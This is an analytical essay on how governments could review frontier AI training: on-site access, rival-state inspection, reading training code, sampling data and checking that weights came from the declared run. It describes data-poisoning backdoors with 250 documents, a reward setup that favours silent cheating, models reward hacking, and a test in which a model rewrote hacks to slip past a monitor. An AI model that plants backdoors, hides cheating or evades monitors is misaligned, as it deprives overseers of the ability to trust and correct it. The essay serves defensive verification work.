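Some of these protections would also expose the review to the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose logging what assessors do and comparing it with the approved scope. The European Commission can have this kind of tracking disabled. Perhaps a third party could keep the log and open it only if there were evidence of a leak.

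It is also hard to separate companies' secrets from the information reviewers need. A person familiar with past dealings between companies and assessors told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be relevant to a model's risks.

Theft is a more concrete worry. In early May 2026, attackers mounted a sustained campaign against METR, probing its public systems, trying stolen passwords and sending deceptive messages to staff. METR had received a tip that the attackers wanted money and may have been after access to frontier models (METR, 2026). It believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. The attack is a reason to review on site, because a thief who breaks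 into an assessor's network gains less if the assessor's credentials work only inside the developer's building. On-site review doesn't protect against a bribed assessor, but developers face the same risk with their own staff.

Critics say there are too few reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's employer sells security services, but the six-day investigation at OpenAI supports his point. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more assessors, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but training people will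 take time. Reviewing one model's weights and code is a smaller job than auditing a company, so six people might manage it if the developer's records are in good order.

The small pool also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own assessors. Having officials appoint the reviewers would take that choice away from the companies, but the small pool might still leave reviewers with conflicts of interest.

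Critics have also said the assessments were too narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the assessment left out what happened after the attack. The November agreements drew stronger criticism because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve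 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Asking the company for access to employees may be good enough when the company is honest and the assessors only need an explanation. But an employee is unlikely to report that the company is hiding something if the company has to know about the conversation. A government review should give reviewers the right to speak to staff privately. It could also adopt Charnock and colleagues' rule that assessors get any further information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

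### Review between rival states

Everything so far assumes that the government has some authority over the developer. If Chinese officials reviewed an American model, or the reverse, the developer's own intelligence services might help it deceive the visitors, and the visitors might be spies. Each side would also distrust the other's computers, because one the visitors brought might copy the weights and one the host provided might fake the results.

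This suspicion extends to the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 accelerators, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Rival states would therefore need hardware they both trust, or a procedure that doesn't depend on trusting the hardware.

Arms-control researchers have a partial solution based on random choice. The host supplies ten identical devices. The visitors pick one at random for the inspection and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the visitors use it instead of dismantling it. If it has tampered with two or more, the visitors are certain to dismantle at least one. With N devices, the host therefore has at most a 1/N chance of getting a doctored device into the inspection without being caught.

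But the visitors have to be able to recognise tampering, which is feasible for simple electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype for inspecting nuclear warheads around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with only a few thousand transistors. It was on the market long before anyone had a reason to sabotage it to defeat such an inspection. Nvidia's B200, by contrast, has 208 billion transistors, and a small malicious change could be very hard to find. The 6502 is too slow to replace it. At a million cycles a second, it would need more than 11 days just to read a terabyte, even at one byte per cycle.

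The visitors could instead bring a server they trust. It would run in a shielded room with no network connection and be destroyed afterwards with both sides watching. The host would not have to trust the server, because it never leaves the site. Using their own server would also free the visitors from relying on the host's computers, but they would still have to trust that the host has given them the right file. A server costing several hundred thousand dollars would be a small expense for two governments.

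The results still have to leave the room, and a malicious server could hide secrets in them. Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty, since a detailed radiation measurement can reveal a weapon's design. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement and displays only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway spent years developing one together. For an AI model, a thousand yes-or-no results could carry at most 1,000 bits, compared with 8 trillion in the weights. But an unexpected "no" comes without an explanation, so the two sides would have to decide beforehand how to respond to one.

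Arms inspections also use a procedure called managed access at sites that contain legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also let the inspectors choose a set number of rooms to enter instead of giving them access to every room. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. International nuclear inspectors work under similar limits. Charnock and colleagues note that these inspectors visit agreed "strategic points", that the host's representatives may accompany them, and that states must consent to each inspector.

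A similar agreement for AI could let a host hide the parts of its training code that make training efficient while showing the parts that determine what the model learns. These parts would often be in the same files, so inspectors and the host would often disagree about what could be hidden. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, so the procedure is untested even for chemicals.

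Timing would be a bigger problem for AI. The chemical treaty allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Traces of a chemical weapon may survive that long, but in the same time a host with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the trillion-weight file off-site 486 times. Chemical inspectors can monitor the vehicles that leave a site while they wait. AI inspectors would have to monitor network connections, and a data centre that serves the public sends out so much encrypted traffic that an extra terabyte might be impossible to spot. The host could prevent the transfer by drastically slowing its connections as soon as the inspectors landed, but that would also cut off its customers.

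## Reading the training code and sampling the training data

Once reviewers have a room, computers and the files, they can start finding out what the code and data do. They won't have time to read everything, so they need to quickly find the parts that shape the model's behaviour.

### Following a run from launch to checkpoint

Reviewers should begin by listing every repository (a store of code with a history of its changes), configuration file and dataset used to build the model. The developer can provide a draft, but the reviewers should compare it with the computing cluster's records of which jobs ran and which files they loaded. They should also check that the list includes every library the programs call. Finally, they should hash each file so they can detect changes between visits.

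Next, the reviewers pick one training run and follow it from the launch command to the saved checkpoint. The command names a configuration file, which holds the run's settings, and may override some of them. The program then loads the starting weights, fetches and filters the data, and updates the weights many times before saving a checkpoint. The reviewers note which file and function handle each step, to separate the code the run used from abandoned experiments. A frontier model usually goes through several runs, so they have to do this for each one.

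Reading the files is not enough to reconstruct a run. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that the same line of code can do something radically different with another version of a library it relies on. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking an engineer to restart the run for a few steps and print every setting and library version the program uses. (Whether the run really produced the weights needs separate checks.)

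The reviewers can then read the parts of the code that do most to shape behaviour.

| Part of the code | What to look for | Example of a serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Which documents the program drops, keeps or exempts | Customers' private messages get through |
| Reward definitions | Everything that adds or subtracts points | Agreeing with a user's mistake earns extra points |
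| Graders (models that score answers) | Their instructions and the exact text they receive | A grader receives text it was never meant to have |
| Safety training | Which requests the model learns to refuse, and at what stage | A later run undoes the refusals |
| Evaluation exclusions | How the developer keeps test questions out of the training data | The exclusions cover only an old version of the test |

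Excluding evaluations from the training data matters because a model trained on a test may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere. Anthropic explains in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it excludes public test sets from training using canary strings, unusual strings of characters that mark a file as test material. This method misses questions that someone has copied without the canary string, so reviewers should also search the data for the questions themselves.

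### What a configuration can reveal

Here is a short invented configuration for a reinforcement-learning run:

```yaml
run: assistant-rl-07
start_from: assistant-sft-03/step-4000
data:
  sources: [coding, web_help, customer_logs]
  exclude: [safety_test_v1]
reward:
  task_solved: 1.0
  reasoning_mentions_cheating: -0.3
grader:
  model: grader-12
  reads: [question, reasoning, answer]
save_to: assistant-rl-07/final
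```

The `customer_logs` source is a problem if the developer promised not to train on customers' messages. The exclusion covers only version 1 of a safety test, so if the reviewers plan to use version 2, the model may have been trained on it. The run starts from an earlier checkpoint, so the reviewers also need to trace the run that produced that checkpoint.

The penalty of 0.3 is more serious. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model can't solve a programming task honestly but can cheat by tampering with the test. It gets 1.0 points if it cheats without mentioning this in its reasoning, 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it cheats and mentions it, and 0 if it fails honestly. Training would therefore favour cheating silently, although the penalty may have been meant to discourage cheating.

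The grader setting could have a similar effect by accident, because it sends the model's reasoning to `grader-12`, which might give lower scores when the reasoning looks bad, though its instructions don't call for this.

Real configurations are likely to be harder to read. The penalty could be inside a function with a bland name or in the written instructions to the grader, so reviewers have to read whatever code or text each setting refers to.

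### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Chains of thought are useful for safety because they sometimes reveal that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI uses them to catch cheating, so it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on them, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had received the chains of thought in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the fault by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

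Anthropic made a similar mistake. It reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected only graphical computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A code review might have caught these errors, but only if reviewers had looked at the code that contained them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If this is right, reviewers who read only the shared training code could have missed the errors, which would have been in the code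 for particular tasks.

Reviewers can check more reliably by reading the inputs the graders received. Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's error. At that error's rate of 8%, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one bad input. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance falls to 78%, and reviewers would need about 200 inputs to reach 95%. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reviewers would have needed at least 30,000 for the same 95% chance. They could automate the check by changing only the chain of thought in a training example and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

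But a reviewer who finds that a grader receives the chain of thought will recognize this as a mistake only if they know the developer meant to avoid it. For an older model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this at all. Government reviewers should therefore ask the developer to write down its training rules before they start reading the code.

OpenAI also investigated whether the accidental grading had done any harm. Access to the chains of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' reasoning stayed about as useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed that a large effect was unlikely, but noted that a rare one could have escaped notice. For example, a model might mention wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gradually learn to stop mentioning it. That would be only 15 in every million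 attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.)

It also judged that OpenAI's evidence would not convince someone who assumed the company was reporting selectively. The most important missing fact was how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is commercially sensitive. On-site reviewers could look it up in the training logs.

### Why the code does not settle how a model behaves

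Even if reviewers understood every line of the training code, they would not know how the model behaves, because the weights also depend on the data, the settings and chance. Two runs of the same code on the same data can produce different models, since the starting weights are random and the program usually shuffles the data. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone in charge of a random process can repeat it until they get the result they want. A developer could likewise train ten models with the same code and release the one it prefers.

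Rice's theorem also limits what code review can establish. No procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever copy a private message into the training data. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that never touches private messages finishes or runs forever, because a new program that runs P and then copies a private message would copy it only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell in every case whether another program finishes.

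Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but reviewers can often prove particular facts about the program they are reviewing, such as that it has no permission to open the file of private messages. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a finished model with limits on the length of its input and output, since someone could in principle try every input. In practice nobody can, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

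Kroll and colleagues mention Rice's theorem as part of a broader argument about software that decides things such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. They argue that disclosing the software's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair.

Kroll and colleagues say that disclosing source code is insufficient because even experts miss flaws in it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, sat in public code for two years, and commercial tools designed to find that type of error missed it. Programmers can also hide flaws deliberately. Kroll and colleagues mention contests in which programmers write code that looks innocent but secretly miscounts votes or leaks information. And people affected by a decision still can't be sure that the disclosed program made it.

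They argue that disclosure is unnecessary because an agency can commit to a rule in advance and use cryptography to prove, without revealing the rule, that it followed it.

The claim that code is insufficient applies even more strongly to language models, because their weights aren't code. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, an abstract by Kroll, extends the claim from source code to the underlying data. But Kroll and colleagues overstate the point for modern training code when they write that, with machine learning, "source code alone teaches a reviewer very little". A reviewer who read the penalty in the invented configuration would learn a lot about what the developer was rewarding, though not how well the training worked.

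Their claim that code is unnecessary applies less well here. A cryptographic proof needs an exact rule. "No grader received the chain of thought" could perhaps be made exact, but "the model won't help anyone make a nerve agent" could not. Even for the rule about graders, someone would have to read the code to check that the proof covered every route by which text could reach a grader. Some of their other objections apply to publishing the code but not to reviewing it confidentially. One is that tax cheats could study published audit rules.

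### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Training data can plant a backdoor in a model even when the training code is harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally.

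The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. But Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage for two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, which they added in a later stage of training, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. An outsider who plants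 text on the web can't control when a model trains on it, but a deceptive developer could put the poisoned examples near the end of training.

Suppose 250 documents in a billion are poisoned. The chance that a random document is one of them is p = 250 ÷ 10⁹, or 1 in 4 million. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample would need about 3 ÷ p, or 12 million, documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Reading them at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.25% chance of including a poisoned document, and the reader would still have to recognise it.

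Random sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 1% of the documents are private messages, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. Sampling also works better on the smaller datasets that developers use late in training. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of about 1,200 has the same chance of including one. Reviewers should therefore sample each stage of training separately, because a sample drawn from all the data would include very little from the small datasets.

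To find rare documents, reviewers would have to search the whole dataset by computer. Gibberish would be easy to find, because a small language model could score every document by how improbable its text is. Reviewers could also search for documents that change language halfway through, unusual phrases that recur in a few hundred otherwise unrelated documents, or sources that bypass the normal filters.

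A search of the training data can produce too many false alarms to review. If it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will produce a million false alarms in a billion clean documents. At one in a million, it would produce only 1,000, which a small team could read.

A deceptive developer who knows what the search looks for can also write documents that avoid it. Anthropic has some evidence about this from monitoring reinforcement learning. Its monitor caught about 90% of the reward hacks in Anthropic's test (ways for a model to score points without properly doing the task). Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples the monitor had reliably caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the tested hacks then fell below the level that would count as a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial because it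 does not train its models against the monitor. But a deceptive developer with a copy of the government's search tools could make just as many attempts, so reviewers should keep those tools secret.

Anthropic's report describes how training examples that each look harmless can together teach a model something unwanted. Reviewers are unlikely to find this by sampling the data or searching it for suspicious documents, so they would have to look for the effect in the model itself.

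### How much AI can help with the reading

Frontier developers don't seem to publish the size of their training code. Suppose the code is a million lines long and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Six people working full time would need about 21 weeks to read it once. If tracing the runs narrows the code to 20,000 lines, they would need a little over two days. These numbers are guesses, but they show why the tracing should come first.

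AI is also making codebases grow faster. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding agent. Those projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month, although the gain faded after two months. The paper also cites data from over 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each change. AI already reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

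AI can scan a lot of code. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the company's security tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical problems and 10,561 high-severity ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show how many problems the tool missed.

Independent tests suggest that AI reviewers miss many errors. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 proposed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The best model accepted 45% of the wrong changes at high effort and 67% at low effort. These rates may overstate how often the models erred, because 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed tests that may have required more than the original request did.

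In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight frontier models shown only the changed lines detected just 15–31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. The models did worse when Kumar added more of the surrounding code to the prompt. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found that reviews improved when a model could explore the whole repository and run the code. Perhaps models benefit from looking up what they need but not from receiving everything at once. If so, reviewers should give an AI tool a working copy of the repository to explore.

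AI reviews are cheap enough to repeat. In Shen and colleagues' test, the largest model's reviews cost about 9 cents each. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested repeated reviews on short programs, some with faults that the visible tests had missed. One review caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight reviews together caught 30%, but they also flagged 16% of the correct programs. Combining 20 reviews from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36% of the correct ones.

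OpenAI accepted that its code-review tool would miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Government reviewers might prefer the opposite, since they are looking for a few serious problems and can set aside time to check false alarms. They should also expect worse results on AI-written code, since Trębacz and colleagues found that their tool caught fewer of the known bugs there than in human-written code.

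These tests mostly involved accidental bugs, while a deceptive developer would try to hide its changes. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge identified adversarial security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. A developer could also falsify its records. In one of Dong's experiments, a conventional program compared reported results with their source files and logs. It caught all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Reviewers should probably use both, especially since a developer that falsifies its training records would try to make them consistent.

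AI may be more useful for narrow questions than for general code review. Reviewers could ask it to list every place where the code might pass a model's chain of thought to a grader, then check each one themselves. They could also measure how much the AI misses by planting faults in a copy of the developer's code, including some that a skilled programmer has tried to hide.

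## Checking that the weights came from the declared training run

Reviewers who have read the training code know what the declared run should have done, but the developer may have produced the weights another way. Reviewers could check this by repeating the whole run. However, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Reviewers can instead repeat a few short stretches of the run, as long as the developer can't predict which ones.

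### Repeating a segment

During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. Someone else can repeat a segment only if the training record includes the checkpoints at both ends, the batches of data in the order the program used them, and the settings, random seeds and software versions. The starting checkpoint must also include the optimiser state, a running record of past gradients that affects the next step.

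The developer hashes all this as training proceeds and lodges the hashes with the reviewers, so that it can't rewrite the record later without being caught. Only then do the reviewers pick segments at random. For each one, they load the starting weights W₀, train on the listed batches, and compare the weights they get (Ŵ) with the weights the developer committed to (W):

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ‖W − W₀‖

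The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the segment moved the weights by 10 units and the repeat ends 0.1 units from the committed weights, the error is 1%. Finally, the reviewers check that the last checkpoint in the record has the same hash as the reviewed copy.

The record takes up a lot of space. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 1.2 terabytes per checkpoint with its optimiser state, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 12 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments to keep for checking. The scientist can delete the rest.

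Language models often train on most of their data only about once, so a frontier developer would have to do this more often, perhaps daily. Over a 35-day run, daily deletion would cut the storage to about 0.35 petabytes plus the segments kept for checking. But reviewers who later became suspicious of a deleted segment couldn't go back to it.

A deceptive developer asked to repeat the segments on its own machines could skip the training and return the checkpoint it had already committed to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust.

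Choi and colleagues suggest, for later research, an option that takes less computation. The developer repeats a segment itself and saves more closely spaced checkpoints, and the reviewers repeat only some of the short pieces between those checkpoints. A dishonest developer could then try to confine the false part to a single piece, so the reviewers should look for any piece in which the weights moved unusually far.

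### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner can produce a training record, which someone who stole the model can't. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random and then reruns the segments of training in which the weights changed most, because a forger who hasn't done the training will probably need a large jump somewhere. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a record too, and so on back to a random start. For a frontier model, a record of only the last run would therefore provide little evidence of where the weights came from.

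Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. But according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found forgeries that took much less work, and one group concluded that fully fixing the problem would require a better theory of how training works. Also, if only the largest changes are checked, a forger who knows this has a reason to keep the false ones small.

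A developer trying to deceive a government is harder to catch than someone who stole the model, because it has the true training record to work from and may be willing to pay for a second training run to hide the first. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore asks for a check that would withstand a forger who spends more than the original training cost. He suggests that the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know the final weights and so can't design a false record that leads to them. Reviewers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

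Choi and colleagues developed the idea of early commitment into a method called proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of any document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the data order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if training followed the procedure.

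They also found a cheap way to test whether the model really trained on the declared data. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has never seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on d

This number is usually highest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing d and then gradually falls. A checkpoint without this pattern probably didn't come from the declared training. Reviewers only need to run the model, not train it. Testing 1% of the data in every segment adds about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training.

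| Way of falsifying the record | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones | The starting weights don't match the seed |
| Inventing, altering or reordering data to push the weights towards a target | The data order doesn't match the seed |
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
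| Filling in that jump with averages of the two checkpoints | The averaged checkpoints haven't memorised their declared data |
| Leaving out some of the declared data | Weaker memorisation in that segment |
| Adding undeclared data | Only repeating the right segment, which an unusually large change in the weights may help to find |

Choi and colleagues tested these defences mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, whose training they divided into 18 segments. They found similar memorisation in models with up to a billion weights. Encouragingly, the effect was stronger in larger models. But it seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less and cheating is also attractive.

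The method can't detect small additions of data or small direct changes to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor. A developer might also disguise a large change by using smaller training steps than it declared.

Baker and colleagues describe the two aims as faithfulness and uniqueness. A record is faithful if running it produces the claimed weights, and unique if the developer couldn't feasibly have produced it without doing the declared training. Repeating segments of the training tests faithfulness, while early commitments help with uniqueness. If a review starts after training has finished and the developer made no commitments, reviewers can still test faithfulness, but a determined developer has had time to construct a false record.

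### How many segments to repeat

If reviewers divide a run into 10,000 equal segments and repeat 60 chosen at random, they use about 0.6% of the original run's compute. The formula for sampling documents also gives the approximate chance of picking at least one false segment, where n = 60 and p is the fraction of segments that are false.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of picking at least one |
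|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.6% |

For a 95% chance of finding a single false segment, reviewers would have to repeat 9,500 of them.

If the original run took 10,000 chips 35 days, each segment took the whole cluster about five minutes. Repeating 60 segments on 100 chips would take three weeks and cost about $150,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. This is a small addition to the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit capable of catching negligence. Most of the expense may come from adapting the training software to run on a smaller cluster.

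The most worrying changes may take up very little of the run. A developer could train away a model's refusals in a short final fine-tuning stage (a small amount of extra training on chosen examples). If this stage took 10 of the run's 10,000 segments, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would have only a 6% chance of including any of the 10. Repeating all 10 would mean redoing only 0.1% of the run. Reviewers should therefore repeat the final stages in full and use random sampling only for the long earlier stages.

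If a developer fine-tunes the model after the last declared checkpoint, a simple comparison of hashes will reveal it. The developer could instead present the altered weights as the result of the last declared segment, but repeating that segment would expose this. Hiding the change in the middle of the run is safer for the developer but may not work as well, because later training can weaken the change, as it did with one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

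Baker and colleagues also suggest running tests that take little compute on every segment, which would help to cover the middle of the run. The memorisation test takes about twice as much compute as the 60 repeats, but it covers all 10,000 segments.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead. Their software computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update and repeats a random 1% of updates during training. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts earlier research had found necessary to poison a model effectively.

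But in these tests, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run. If only one update is false, the software has just a 1% chance of repeating it. The faster version also relies on a scrambled program that the developer supposedly can't imitate or modify. That is a strong assumption, because the developer controls the machines and may have months to study the program.

A cryptographic proof could cover every update without showing reviewers the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Skipping an update, changing a setting or swapping in an unapproved example should make the proof fail. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), small add-ons are the natural place to start because the large base model stays fixed, and developers can combine the proofs for each update into one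 certificate.

These proofs are still very slow for full training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 100 billion would need nearly three hours per update. Reviewers who are allowed to see the data on site can repeat the fine-tuning instead, so the proofs would be more useful between rival states.

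### Why an honest repeat can give different weights

Even when the developer has declared everything accurately, reviewers who rerun the training may get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

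Training splits an enormous number of such additions among thousands of chips. Their order can depend on the number of chips, their type, the software version and how many examples the chips process together. Some programs also add results in the order they arrive, so the same machine can give different answers on different days. In training, each small difference affects the next update, so the two runs gradually diverge.

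Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect on a finished model in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable next token, so in theory every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

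The main cause was that the server processed requests in groups whose size depended on how busy it was, and the group size affected the order in which numbers were added. He and colleagues rewrote the relevant programs to use the same order for any group size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55 and an improved version took 42. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the programmers hadn't spent much effort on making it fast.

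Large training runs can also be exactly repeatable. Google reported in 2022 that it could restart the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from any checkpoint and get identical results. Its software performed the calculations in a fixed order, and the step number alone determined which data went into each batch.

Getting identical results from a repeated training run is harder on different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did it in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by calculating with extra digits, rounding the results and recording which way to round the close cases. Their results matched exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

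### Whether reviewers need an exact match

Some engineers object that exact repetition is impractical across a whole company. A single unrepeatable part of the software is enough to prevent an exact match, whether it is in the data pipeline, a closed-source library that the developer can't modify, or the communication between chips. Any software update could introduce such a part. Honest developers would have to keep all their software repeatable on every project, which would give them a reason to move their work to machines that nobody monitors.

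PaLM is good evidence that large runs can be repeatable, but it was one model trained with one company's tightly controlled software. A stronger argument is that a review needs only the declared runs to be repeatable. The developer could preserve a working copy of the software for each of those runs without changing its other projects. Repeatable software also benefits developers, because it makes faults easier to find and can make reinforcement learning more stable.

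Reviewers can also accept small differences. They could repeat a few segments several times on the same hardware, measure how much the honest results vary, and set a limit slightly above that. The limit must not be too strict. If 1% of honest segments exceed it, a review of 60 segments has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Reviewers should repeat any failed segment, saving checkpoints more often to find where the results diverge. A failure that begins at a software update probably has an innocent explanation, which the developer's engineers should be able to demonstrate.

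A limit loose enough to allow for honest differences can also hide small undeclared changes to the data. If a run of 20 trillion tokens is divided into 10,000 segments, each segment contains 2 billion tokens, so one undeclared document of 1,000 tokens would probably make too little difference to exceed the limit. An exact repeat of that segment would reveal it. If the developer scattered 250 such documents across 250 segments, 60 exact repeats would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, while approximate repeats might find none. Exact repetition therefore seems more worth the expense when reviewers are looking for planted backdoors than when they only want to know whether the developer described its data accurately in broad terms. Neither method would catch poisoned documents in the declared data, since the repeat would use them too.

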